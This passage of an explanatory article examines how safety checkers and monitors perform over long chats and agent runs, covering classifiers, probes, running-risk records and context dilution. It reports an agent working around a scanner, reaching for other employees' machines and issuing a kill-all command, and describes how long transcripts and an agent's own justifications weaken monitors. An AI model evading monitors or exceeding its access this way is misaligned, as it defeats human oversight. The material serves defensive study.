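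Suppose the checker also reads the earlier turns, where a threat against the former partner appears in 80% of the harmful sessions and 5% of the harmless ones, and nothing else distinguishes them. TV is then 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75, and the ceiling rises to 0.5 + 0.375 = 87.5%. The checker reaches this ceiling by flagging every session that contains a threat, which catches 80% of the harmful sessions and passes 95% of the harmless ones.

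Even this ceiling may not be good enough for a product. Balanced accuracy gives harmful and harmless sessions equal weight, but harmful ones are rare. If one session in 10,000 is harmful, the rule flags 80 of the 100 harmful sessions in a million and 49,995 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 626 is correct. The earlier threat is evidence, but it is a better reason to ask the user a question than to refuse to answer.

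Removing context from a conversation can lower the best accuracy a safety check could achieve or leave it unchanged, but can never raise it. Any rule that works on the trimmed conversation also works on the full one, because the checker can trim the text itself and then apply the rule.

Actual checkers often perform far below the ceiling, though, and a shorter input may help when they do. Xu asked nine language models to monitor a service with many customers and decide whether the assistant had given one customer another's data. In the easiest version, the leaked value was obviously the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. TV was 1 and a 20-line program got every case right, but the language models averaged 60.9%.

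Much of this gap arose because the models hadn't been told what to look for. When Xu added an instruction to check whether the value suited the field, the average for the seven models tested both ways rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. When the harmful and harmless sessions were indistinguishable, the models stayed at chance even with this instruction, as the formula requires. They also stayed at chance when Xu lengthened such sessions from 2 turns to 64, because extra turns help only if they differ between harmful and harmless sessions.

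Xu gave the models the option of answering that they couldn't verify a case, but they chose it only 12.6% of the time on cases that were provably impossible to decide. Otherwise they guessed. One model approved 98% of the leaks, and another blocked 81% of the clean sessions. A checker that receives only turn 58 may likewise return a confident verdict when it should request more of the conversation.

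*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where less context worked better. The researchers tested a detector that uses a model's internal calculations to recognize attempts to get around the model's safeguards. The test set had 537 human-written attempts and 2,000 real conversations as the harmless group. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

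With Llama 3.1 8B, scoring each user message separately and keeping the highest score gave an AUROC of 0.81, while joining all the user's messages and scoring them together gave 0.74. Sheta and colleagues attribute the lower score to dilution, in which the harmless text around a revealing message weakens its signal. With Qwen2.5-7B, the joined text did slightly better, at 0.59 compared with 0.56 for single messages, but both results are close to chance. A company can't assume that either method is better without testing its own checker.

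Neither scoring messages singly nor scoring them joined together worked on a second set of attempts, in which the conversation moved gradually toward its goal. Single messages gave an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. Joined messages gave 0.32, so harmful sessions usually scored lower than ordinary ones. The detector checked only users' messages, but the unsafe content in these conversations typically appeared in the model's replies.

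### Reading the reply together with the request

In Anthropic's earlier safeguards, an input classifier checked the request, and an output classifier checked the reply without seeing the request. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* attributes part of the old system's weakness to this separation. Anthropic therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the designs by how well they withstood red-teaming, which rewards people for breaking a system. The testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A failure counted as serious if a single approach got answers to more than five of the questions, each graded on a rubric as at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

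| System | Serious failures | Red-team queries | Failures per 100,000 queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of a probe and an exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

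The exchange classifier's failure rate was less than half that of the separate classifiers, but there were only 15 failures in total. If the two systems were equally robust, chance would produce a difference at least this large in the exchange classifier's favor about a quarter of the time. Results from the later systems also favor the exchange classifier. Together, the three systems that use one had 8 serious failures in 993,000 queries, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. However, Anthropic had also moved to newer classifiers by then and changed half of the questions and the rewards.

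The two systems also protected different models, with the separate classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier guarding Claude Opus 4. *Constitutional Classifiers++* argues that this difference matters little, because earlier work found that robustness depends mostly on the classifier.

The difference between the classifiers is harder to dismiss, because some of the improvement may come from using a stronger model rather than from giving it more context. The older system used a small internal model to check the replies, while the newer one used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, which increased the computing power needed for the safeguards by half.

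Anthropic set both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. In production, the exchange classifier refused about half as many queries as the older system. The periods and traffic differed, but there is no sign that reading the request and reply together made the classifier refuse more readily.

An exchange classifier suits the medication case, where the user's question and a reply telling him to go ahead are worrying together. In the ex-partner case, the question and a helpful answer both look ordinary, so a classifier given only that exchange would still be close to the 50% ceiling. Anthropic's version evaluates the reply within the full conversation, so it at least has access to turn 4.

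### False alarms over a whole session

A checker that runs on every message has a new chance to make a mistake each time. Suppose it flags 0.1% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent. The probability of at least one false alarm in a harmless session of 200 messages is

1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

so about 18% of such sessions have one. A session of 58 messages has a 5.6% chance. Halving the rate to 0.05%, the share of production queries that Anthropic's final system refused, would still affect 9.5% of harmless 200-message sessions if all of those refusals were mistakes.

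The false alarms probably aren't independent. A novelist working on a thriller may set off the check repeatedly, while someone fixing a spreadsheet never does. In that case, fewer than 18% of sessions have a false alarm, but some have several, and the average is still 0.2 per session. A checker with a low false-alarm rate per message can therefore be almost unusable for a small group of people.

Repeated checking also gives a checker more chances to catch something. If it has a 20% chance of catching each harmful message, it has about an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰), again assuming independence. Repeated checking helps little when risk accumulates across turns, because every turn falls below the threshold for the same reason.

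To keep the false-alarm rate for a 200-message session at 1%, a designer would have to cut the rate per message from 0.1% to 0.005%. The stricter threshold would let more harm through. The designer could instead treat the whole session as one test that continues as new evidence arrives. *E-valuator* (2025) and *CURA* (2026) do this for AI agents. Their alarms are designed to flag runs that are failing at their task rather than dangerous ones, but the same statistical methods apply to both.

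One version of *CURA*'s alarm works like a gambler's bankroll. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets at each step that something is wrong with the run. If the run is normal, the bets are fair at best, and there is a limit to how likely the gambler is to get rich. With Mₜ as the bankroll after step t,

Pr(Mₜ ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

For a false-alarm limit of α = 0.10, the alarm goes off when the bankroll reaches 10 units, so no more than 10% of normal runs should ever trigger it, however long they last. The measured rate was 9.7%. *E-valuator* also stayed within its chosen limit on every dataset tested.

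Stricter limits on false alarms lead to more missed failures. A second *CURA* alarm, which uses a fixed threshold, caught an average of 41% of failing runs when false alarms were limited to 10%, and 24% when they were limited to 5%. A safety check with the same results at the 5% limit would miss about three in four harmful sessions and wrongly flag up to 5% of harmless ones.

Such limits also hold only for sessions like the ones used to set the alarm. Sheta and colleagues chose a threshold using harmless conversations written by an AI model, and it flagged 9% of them. The same threshold flagged 91% of the real conversations. Real users paste in odd text, play roles and discuss upsetting things, and some conversations in the harmless group contained attempts to get around safeguards.

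### Keeping a running record

One simple record for a stateful check, long used in factory quality control, is a cumulative sum. Each turn adds its risk score minus a fixed allowance, and the total never goes below zero:

Rₜ = max(0, Rₜ₋₁ + g(t) − k)

With an allowance of k = 0.2 and an alarm at 1, a session that scores 0.3 on every turn adds 0.1 to its running total each turn and sets off the alarm on turn 10. If a session scores 0.1 throughout, its total stays at zero. A check with a single-turn threshold of 0.7 would pass both sessions.

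The novelist's murder scenes might also score 0.3 on every turn. If the single-turn score is slightly too high for a certain kind of harmless conversation, the error accumulates in the sum just as evidence would.

A running record can hold specific facts instead of only a total. In *NEXUS*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that checks an agent's planned actions before the agent carries them out. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to send data to an outside address, but doing one after the other can leak the file. The monitor's record therefore lists the data already exposed, the permissions used, earlier unsafe attempts and the total cost. With this record, the monitor caught the critical step in all 95 harmful sessions, compared with none without it, and raised no false alarms in 25 harmless sessions.

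Hossain and colleagues wrote these sessions themselves, and the types of harm in them closely match the facts the record stores. They haven't tested the record on real sessions. Twenty-five harmless sessions are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since the study's confidence interval for that rate extends to nearly 14%.

The same monitor did poorly on a public test in which harmful and harmless tasks often use the same tools. It received the list of tools but not the user's request. Its published precision and recall imply a balanced accuracy of about 51%, close to what the TV formula predicts when harmful and harmless inputs are nearly the same. Keeping a record wouldn't fix this, because the input didn't include the user's purpose.

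A well-chosen record may work better than giving a checker more text. Xu cites an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland on harmful changes spread across several updates to a codebase. Monitors that received more of the raw history remained easy to evade. Adding a monitor that tracked suspicious links between updates reduced the share of gradual attacks that went undetected from 93% to 47%.

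### Three signals and a learned score

Mishra and colleagues tried to build a running record for ordinary conversations as well as for agents. It follows three signals:

- **Drift** measures how far the conversation has moved from its opening purpose. The system turns the opening and a current summary into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compares them.
- **Disclosure** measures how much the model has revealed about each person or organization. Sensitive details count for more, and the system squares the share of a profile that is complete. Two of six details about a person give (2/6)² ≈ 0.11, while five give (5/6)² ≈ 0.69.
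- **Softening** measures whether the model's refusals and hedges have become less frequent, by default over a window of six turns.

After scaling the signals to run from 0 to 1, Mishra and colleagues first combined them with fixed weights:

risk = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × disclosure + 0.20 × softening

This barely separated harmful sessions from harmless ones. On 240 synthetic sessions of eight turns each, the AUROC was 0.60, and a threshold meant to catch 90% of harmful sessions also flagged two-thirds of the harmless ones. Drift rises whenever people change the subject, which they do often. The disclosure signal ranked some harmless sessions above harmful ones, because harmless conversations about Marie Curie and Alan Turing contained more recognizable names than harmful ones about invented people.

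The researchers then trained a neural network, CRA-Net, to combine the three signals. After each turn, it uses the signals and a few other measurements, such as the length of the reply, to update an internal state that it carries to the next turn. It uses that state to calculate the probability that the session is harmful. CRA-Net has about 52,000 parameters, compared with billions in a typical chatbot.

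CRA-Net reached an AUROC of 0.99 on the synthetic sessions, but part of this came from recognizing stock phrases. When the researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword the sessions' templates and retrained the network on the new versions, the AUROC fell to 0.83. A variant trained to ignore the type of harm scored 0.92 on both the original and reworded sessions.

A harder test used 750 harmful sessions written by people, none of them used to train the network, and 222 harmless real chats. CRA-Net's AUROC was 0.919, and the variant's was 0.929. For comparison, two guard models were given the full transcripts. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695, and Qwen3Guard scored 0.997.

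Qwen3Guard, the most accurate checker in this comparison, kept no record between checks and reread the whole conversation each time. CRA-Net's advantages over it are practical. Updating CRA-Net's score after every turn takes little compute, and the system gives some indication of which signal raised the score. CRA-Net also did much better than Llama Guard 3, even though it kept only a few measurements and Llama Guard 3 had the full transcript, so having the full transcript does not guarantee an accurate check.

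The AUROC reported for Qwen3Guard conflicts with another number in the same results, so one of the two must be wrong. The results list a false-alarm rate of 100% at the threshold that catches 90% of harmful sessions, which would limit the AUROC to about 0.95.

A detector with a good AUROC can still raise alarms at the wrong times, because AUROC measures how well it ranks harmful sessions above harmless ones, while a product needs a cutoff. At the threshold chosen on synthetic data, CRA-Net caught only 20.7% of the human-written harmful sessions and flagged 1.8% of the harmless ones. The variant was extremely sensitive to its threshold, flagging every harmless real chat in one test at 0.476 and none at 0.492.

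Mishra and colleagues also found that session length can easily distort such results. In an older dataset, CoSafe, all 750 sessions with gradual escalation had three user turns, and all 1,050 comparison sessions had one, so counting turns separated the groups perfectly. The fixed-weight score had an AUROC of 0.9999 on this dataset. When the researchers compared the same 750 sessions with harmless three-turn chats, its AUROC fell to 0.083, which means it ranked the harmless chat above the harmful one in about nine in ten pairs.

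A running total is especially prone to this problem because it tends to grow as a session gets longer. The human-written test avoids this by using three user turns in every session. But its harmful and harmless sessions come from different collections, so a network could partly be learning to tell the collections apart by their style.

Three turns is also a very short conversation for testing a record of accumulated risk. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) uses a broader set of 14,038 conversations of 2 to 102 turns, but the average is only 9.3 turns. CRA-Net's results don't show how it would behave by turn 58.

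CRA-Net also had trouble with unfamiliar types of harm. When the researchers trained it on four types and tested it on a fifth, the average AUROC was 0.63, and for two of the five types it was below 0.5. These signals seem to capture particular patterns of escalation more than harm in general.

The designer of a record also has to decide how long to keep entries. For long sessions, Mishra and colleagues recommend letting old entries fade and keeping only the riskiest ones. They acknowledge that a short window can miss something that comes up on turn 5 and returns on turn 45. The gap in the ex-partner case is 54 turns, so a record that fades quickly will no longer include the anger by then. But if entries never fade, a single bad moment will count against the user for the rest of the session.

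What the record stores matters as much as how long it lasts. Any record is a reduced version of the conversation, so even the best checker can't judge better from it than from the full transcript. If the record keeps only a risk score of 0.4 from turn 4, the checker can't tell on turn 58 whether the public-records question is related to the earlier anger. A note that the user was furious with a former partner would let it connect the two. In the novelist's session, a rising score would count against the user, while a note that the violence belongs to a thriller would help.

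### Monitoring an agent's whole run

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had moved from judging single actions to monitoring whole runs, after problems with its long-running internal model. In one run, the model tried to recover solutions that other systems had submitted privately. A scanner blocked its first attempt, and the model worked around the scanner. OpenAI concluded that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though no one would have approved the outcome.

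The model had written, in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get past the scanner. A monitor that read the whole run would have seen these statements. The intention is easier to detect here than in the ex-partner case, where the user may never say why they want the information, but detecting it this way depends on the model continuing to state its intentions.

OpenAI's new monitor reviews the run as it develops and checks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and can let the work continue if the alarm was false. A false alarm therefore delays the task instead of ending it. This suits a company's own staff, who presumably don't want their agent to break the rules. It would suit the medication case less well, where the user is pressing for the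 unsafe answer.

To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low in severity. It didn't report how many situations it tested or what share of the actions the safeguards caught. The model also doesn't always repeat its earlier behavior in a replay, so some runs may have contained fewer misaligned actions to catch.

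Some of the low-severity misses are debatable. In one, the model connected to other machines under its owner's account and tried and failed to reach other employees' machines, with no good reason. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. The damage was small in both cases, partly because the attempts failed.

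OpenAI chose the situations because the model had already gone wrong in them, so the replay can't show how often the monitor interrupts harmless work. OpenAI described the first version as deliberately conservative and said it was still tuning the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions. It also reported no serious circumvention in the first several weeks after restoring access. That is encouraging, but access was limited, and OpenAI didn't say how many runs took place in those weeks or how long the runs lasted.

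## Whether a checker that reads everything holds up on long transcripts

Qwen3Guard separated harmful from harmless sessions almost perfectly by rereading the whole conversation each time, but those conversations had only three user turns. By turn 58, such a checker has to find the evidence in about 23,000 tokens, and a coding agent's run can exceed 500,000 tokens.

A long transcript can make a checker less accurate in two ways. Harmless text may make the harmful part harder to detect. The earlier conversation may also bias the checker, as it can bias the conversational model. In the medication case, fifty turns of complaints about side effects might make a reply that approves of stopping look reasonable to both.

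A researcher could separate dilution from persuasion by giving a checker the same harmful exchange three times: alone, after 20,000 tokens of unrelated harmless text, and after 20,000 tokens of pleading. Dilution would explain any extra misses after the unrelated text, and persuasion would explain any further increase after the pleading. Most available tests measure dilution, perhaps because unrelated text is easy to add.

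### Probes on inputs of a million tokens

Google DeepMind found that input length was a major obstacle when it developed probes for its Gemini models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Each probe reads activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores every token and combines the scores into one verdict.

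The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts and a few multi-turn conversations, then tested them on prompts padded with whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the others, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

The researchers ran the same test on three Gemini models that received the prompt along with an instruction to classify it:

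| Checker | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe, attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe, attention-weighted, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Probe, highest single tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
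| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% |

The plain-average probe caught 86% of the short attacks and almost none of the long ones. The arithmetic explains why. Suppose a text contains 20 harmful tokens that each score +5, and every other token scores −1. In a text of 100 tokens, the average is

(20 × 5 − 80 × 1) / 100 = +0.2

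and in a text of 10,000 tokens, it is

(20 × 5 − 9,980 × 1) / 10,000 ≈ −0.99

With an alarm threshold of zero, the probe flags the short text and passes the long one, although the harmful words are identical. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much. A harmless text averages −1, and the harmful words raise that average by only 0.012 at 10,000 tokens and 0.00013 at 900,000. Ordinary variation between harmless texts would easily hide such small increases.

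### Weighted averages and maxima

An attention-weighted probe learns to give some tokens more weight in the average. Suppose it gives each harmful token 20 times the weight of a harmless one. The 100-token text then scores (20 × 20 × 5 − 80) / (20 × 20 + 80) = +4.0, a much clearer signal than the unweighted +0.2. But the 10,000-token text still scores about −0.77. With these numbers, the score turns negative at around 2,000 tokens, so the weighting helps with longer texts but doesn't solve the problem.

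In Kramár and colleagues' published results, the attention-weighted probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts and missed 88% of the attacks, as dilution would predict. Yet they write that attention weighting makes the opposite error, raising too many false alarms on long inputs. That could happen if a harmless token received an enormous weight and a positive score, because it would then dominate the average, and a longer text has more tokens that could do this.

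The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments avoids averaging over the whole text. It slides a window of ten tokens along the input, calculates an attention-weighted average inside each window, and keeps the highest result:

score = max over t of ( Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ )

Here vⱼ is the score of token j, αⱼ is its weight, and both sums run over the ten tokens that end at position t. In the example, if the 20 harmful tokens are adjacent, some window contains only harmful tokens, so the highest average is 5. Adding harmless text around them can't lower that maximum, so it is the same whether the text has 100 tokens or 10,000. The selected probe missed only 3% of the long attacks, even though it had no training on long prompts.

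An automated search through about 2,500 probe designs also led to ones that take maxima, which suggests that this solution doesn't just reflect one team's preference.

The activations in a ten-token window reflect the earlier conversation too, so the thriller can already affect the probe's score for the novelist's threatening line.

The attention weights also help when the harmful tokens are scattered. Suppose a window contains one harmful token that scores +5 and nine harmless tokens that score −1 each, and the harmful token has 20 times the weight of each of the others. The window scores (20 × 5 − 9) / (20 + 9) ≈ +3.1, whereas a plain average would be (5 − 9) / 10 = −0.4. But at least one token still has to score above the threshold, because a weighted average can't exceed the highest score in its window. Windows therefore don't solve the problem of risk that accumulates over individually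 mild turns, unless the activations at a late turn already reflect the pattern.

A maximum also gives harmless text more chances to produce a false peak. Suppose each separate ten-token window of harmless text has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others. A 100-token text has ten such windows and a 0.001% chance of a false alarm. A 900,000-token text has 90,000, which gives

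1 − (1 − 0.000001)⁹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 8.6%

The figure is about 0.2% for the 23,200 tokens of a 58-turn chat. Averaging over ten tokens makes a false peak less likely, because one odd token counts for less unless it also receives a large weight. Probes that kept the highest single tokens caught all or nearly all long attacks, but their false-alarm rates on long harmless prompts varied widely. One version with ten attention heads (parallel sets of weights) flagged 8% of these prompts, and its twenty-head counterpart flagged 82%.

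A maximum also can never fall, which is awkward in a chat product. If the novelist's session produces a falsely high score on turn 12, every later check of the whole session will give the same result unless the designer discards old scores.

Training on long prompts also reduced the attention-weighted probe's miss rate, from 88% to 1.3%, with few false alarms. But the activations for a full set of million-token prompts don't fit in the memory of the chips used for training, and the workarounds made training 22 times as expensive. The choice between changing the probe and changing its training data therefore depends mostly on cost.

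### The cascade and what it leaves unsolved

Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model in a cascade. The probe passes inputs that score below its lower threshold, flags those that score above its upper threshold, and sends the rest to the language model to decide.

When the probe deferred 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower error than either component alone. A cascade could also beat Flash alone with about a fiftieth of the compute. Deferring more inputs eventually made the results worse, because the probe was sometimes right where Flash was wrong. The error measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss, and the error bars are wide enough to leave the exact ranking of the systems uncertain.

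A cascade can't correct a mistake that the probe makes with confidence, and dilution causes this kind of mistake. A plain-average probe gives a long attack nearly the same score as harmless code, so the score falls below the lower threshold and the language model never receives the input. The first stage therefore has to handle long inputs on its own, even when the second stage is more capable.

Google DeepMind used these findings when it added probes to the public versions of Gemini. The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, compared with 14% for Flash, and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as a story, compared with 21% for Flash. The study covers only what users send to the model, so it doesn't show whether a probe can catch a harmful reply or stop one partway through.

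The study's closest test of sway is its set of attacks over several turns. Flash and Pro each missed 5 percentage points more of these than of the short attacks, although both had performed well on a million tokens of code. A conversation that starts innocently may be harder to judge than a long one. But the harmful requests in the two sets differ, and the probes were trained on only 41 such conversations, so the requests themselves or a lack of training data could explain the extra misses.

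### Language models as readers of long transcripts

The three Gemini models received the same instruction and prompts, but only Flash Lite lost much accuracy on the long prompts. It missed 55% of the long attacks, five times its miss rate on short ones, while Flash and Pro did about as well on long prompts as on short ones. A designer who chose Flash Lite for its price after testing it on short prompts would not have seen this drop.

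Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) tested dilution more cleanly in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*. They built numbered lists of unrelated sentences from social media and Wikipedia comments, some of them toxic, offensive or hateful, and asked three small open models for the numbers of the harmful ones. Most lists ran from 600 to 6,000 tokens.

When harmless sentences were added and the number of harmful ones stayed the same, the models missed more of the harmful sentences, and a larger share of their alarms were false. The models detected explicit abuse more easily than implied abuse. Llama 3 8B detected harmful sentences most easily in the first third of a list and least easily in the last third.

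The models usually flagged about the right number of sentences as harmful but often picked the wrong ones. A rough estimate of how much harm a session contains may be enough for a checker that only decides whether a human should review it, but a checker that blocks individual replies must identify which ones are harmful.

Judging each sentence separately produced many false alarms. On the toxic-comment data, Llama 3 caught 98% of the toxic sentences this way, but only 28% of the sentences it flagged were toxic. When it had other sentences for comparison, it flagged a smaller, more realistic share, and in some of the shorter lists this improved the overall balance between misses and false alarms.

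These were small models reading random sentences, so the results may be weak evidence of how a capable checker would handle a real conversation. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, three of the leading models of spring 2026. They showed each model transcripts in which a coding agent does something subtly dangerous, and asked whether each one contained harmful actions. The instruction resembled one that Anthropic uses to review agents' work after the fact.

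All three models missed the dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens of harmless coding came first. These ratios don't give the miss rates themselves, so the model with the larger ratio could still be the safer choice. For example, a thirtyfold increase could take a miss rate from 1% to 30%, while a twofold increase could take it from 30% to 60%. Earlier tests had rarely used transcripts longer than 100,000 tokens.

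Detection also depended on the position of the dangerous action, and was worst when harmless text both preceded and followed it. For a model answering without extended reasoning, detection fell to 5% with 500,000 tokens before the action and 100,000 after it. Detection fell much less for Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning. The small models, by contrast, had difficulty with the end of a list, so a designer can't assume that checkers will always be reliable on the same part of a transcript.

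Several remedies helped to some extent:

- Reasoning for longer before the verdict usually improved detection, though not for every model and test.
- Repeating the check as the run progressed gave the model a chance to judge each action while it was still near the end of the text.
- Reminders to look for harmful actions, placed throughout the record, helped with obvious actions but not with subtle ones surrounded by 300,000 tokens on each side.

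Repeated checks use more computing power and give the checker more chances to raise a false alarm. Training the checker was less promising. Martin and Roger trained GPT-4.1 to spot one-line harmful actions in real records, and it got much better at that but not measurably better at finding subtler harmful actions. Training it on a made-up exercise, such as checking a log of company spending against a policy, made it worse at finding the subtler actions. The model may have learned to notice text that looks out of place, which is only part of a checker's job.

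### More text can also make a checker suspicious

Long transcripts can push a checker toward false alarms instead. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) had Claude models monitor an agent that reads a user's emails and pays what she owes her friends. They lengthened the runs with harmless email and file searches and created pairs of runs that differed only in whether the agent broke a rule. The monitor rated how suspicious each run was on a scale from 1 to 5.

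The measure of success was the average rating of the harmful runs minus that of the harmless ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this gap shrank to roughly zero in runs over 50,000 tokens. Above 30,000 tokens, the monitors sometimes rated harmless behavior as more suspicious than harmful behavior.

This doesn't contradict Martin and Roger's finding that monitors miss more. They adjusted the monitors' instructions to keep false alarms on harmless records below 2%, so a monitor that could no longer tell harmful records from harmless ones would mostly miss harm. Without that adjustment, it might flag both kinds. A company that tracks only false alarms or only missed harm could wrongly conclude that its checker handles long transcripts.

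Yang and colleagues largely restored the gap by having one model extract the relevant facts from the full run and another judge only those facts. The gap rose above 1.5 points for most types of violation, even in runs over 50,000 tokens. The weakest model gained little on the harder violations, and the neutral list of facts sometimes no longer showed that anything was wrong.

The improvement may come as much from better instructions as from the split. For each type of violation, the researchers told the extracting model which facts to collect, while the ordinary monitor had only a general instruction to look for concerning behavior. Under that instruction, actions without explicit authorization did not count as suspicious, even though one of the violations was spending money from a category the user had ruled out. Xu's monitors also improved greatly when the instruction named what to check.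 A fair comparison would give the ordinary monitor the same guidance.

### When the extra text is evidence

A real conversation usually gives the checker new information about what the user wants as it gets longer, while unrelated code or email searches only add length. In *ObjexMT*, Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025) gave six language models 2,817 conversations in which a user pursues a harmful goal over several turns. Each model had to state the goal in one sentence, and GPT-4.1 compared each answer with the correct one.

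All six models did better on longer transcripts, and they improved most between the second and third quarters of the length range. The very short transcripts contained too little information to judge. This is consistent with balanced accuracy having an upper limit that informative turns can raise.

However, "long" here means more than 4,000 characters, or perhaps 1,000 tokens, and even the longest transcripts are far shorter than those on which other researchers found trouble. The three collections of conversations also varied greatly in difficulty, with average accuracy of 81% on the human-written ones and 24% on an automatically produced set. If the easier collections had longer transcripts, some of the apparent benefit of length would be due to the easier conversations.

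Even with this benefit, the models identified the user's goal only 47% to 61% of the time. When a model reported confidence of 90% or more, it was still wrong in 15% to 48% of cases, depending on the model. Kim and colleagues suggest letting a judge act only when it is confident, but for most of these models that would leave many errors.

Some agents' longer runs are easier to monitor too. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026), a model's visible reasoning generally revealed more about its hidden side tasks as its runs grew longer, possibly because it is harder to keep hiding them over many steps.

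In the ex-partner case, the full transcript would give a checker the anger on turn 4, which it needs, but could dilute it with 53 turns on other, mostly irrelevant subjects. In the medication case, nearly every turn is relevant to what the user wants, so dilution should matter less, and the risk that the user's pleading sways the checker should matter more. A good record on padded transcripts doesn't show that a checker can read fifty turns of pleading and still recognize the final reply as unsafe.

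### Testing a particular checker

Another experiment by Xu shows how differently length can affect models, even with identical material and clear instructions. The task was again to detect whether an assistant had given one customer another's data. This time, the monitor received two runs of the same session, the second with other customers' data changed, and was told to block the value the assistant stated if it differed between the runs. The value appeared in the middle of the session, among tool calls and their results.

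As the sessions grew from 2 turns to 64, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen2.5-72B fell from nearly perfect to barely better than chance, losing up to 39 percentage points of balanced accuracy. The other five models stayed level or gained up to 9 points. The average across all seven declined smoothly, but no single model followed that pattern.

Neither size nor accuracy on short sessions predicted which models would fail. Llama 3.3 70B held up, while Qwen2.5-72B, which is about the same size, did not. The exact numbers probably won't carry over, because the sessions were synthetic, the models are fairly old, and products rarely have a second run to compare with. But short tests can also mislead outside monitoring. On *LOCA-bench* (2026), which tests agents on other tasks, leading and open-source models performed similarly at 8,000 tokens. A gap appeared at around 32,000 tokens and widened until the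 leading models were two to three times as accurate.

How well a checker holds up on long transcripts thus depends on how it combines evidence, what its model was trained on, whether it reasons before answering and what its instructions mention. It also depends on how much of the transcript is relevant, how explicit the harm is and where it appears. A score under one combination of these conditions is therefore weak evidence of performance under another. A checker that does well on million-token code files could fail on a 23,000-token conversation full of emotional appeals, and the reverse is just as possible.

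A useful test would place the same harmful exchange early, in the middle and late in sessions as long as the product's real ones. It would include both persuasive and unrelated histories, as well as long harmless sessions from real users to measure false alarms. Reliably detecting a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 20% takes about 200 harmful sessions at each length, and more if the company also wants separate results for each position and type of history. The company would have to repeat the test whenever it replaced the checker's model or rewrote its instructions, since either change can affect how well the checker works on long sessions.

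## Hiding the assistant's own words from the checker

The conversational model writes much of any long transcript, so a checker that reads everything also reads that model's explanations of its own behavior. A designer can remove those explanations and still show the checker what the user asked for and what the model did.

A check is independent to the extent that the assistant can influence its verdict only through actions. A check can be stateless without being independent. Qwen3Guard, for example, kept no record between checks but read everything the assistant had written. A stateful check could be more independent than Qwen3Guard if its record held only the user's requests and the assistant's completed actions.

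A check can lose its independence in several ways, and fixing one doesn't fix the others. The checker may read the model's justifications and accept them. It may run in the model's own context, where the action under review appears as the checker's own earlier turn. It may also be a copy of the model, or a closely related one, and miss the same problems.

Companies train agents to finish tasks, and Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that this creates pressure to treat a required approval as one more obstacle. An agent may then write a plausible reason for going ahead, such as that the user implicitly approved the action earlier. It needn't be lying, since a sincere mistake can be just as persuasive. Hiding the agent's words keeps a false reason from misleading the checker, and if the reason is true, the user's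 messages and the agent's actions should usually support it anyway.

*Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research on how an assistant's words can mislead a checker. Removing those words can help a checker that they would have misled, although the total-variation bound shows that removing text can't raise the best accuracy a checker could achieve.

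### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. It originally asked the user to approve most of these actions, and users approved 93% of the requests. In March 2026, Anthropic published *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a system where a separate classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place. It works as follows:

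1. Claude proposes a tool call, such as a shell command or a web request.
2. The software lets some calls through without a check. These include reading and searching files, and editing files inside the project, where the user can review the changes later.
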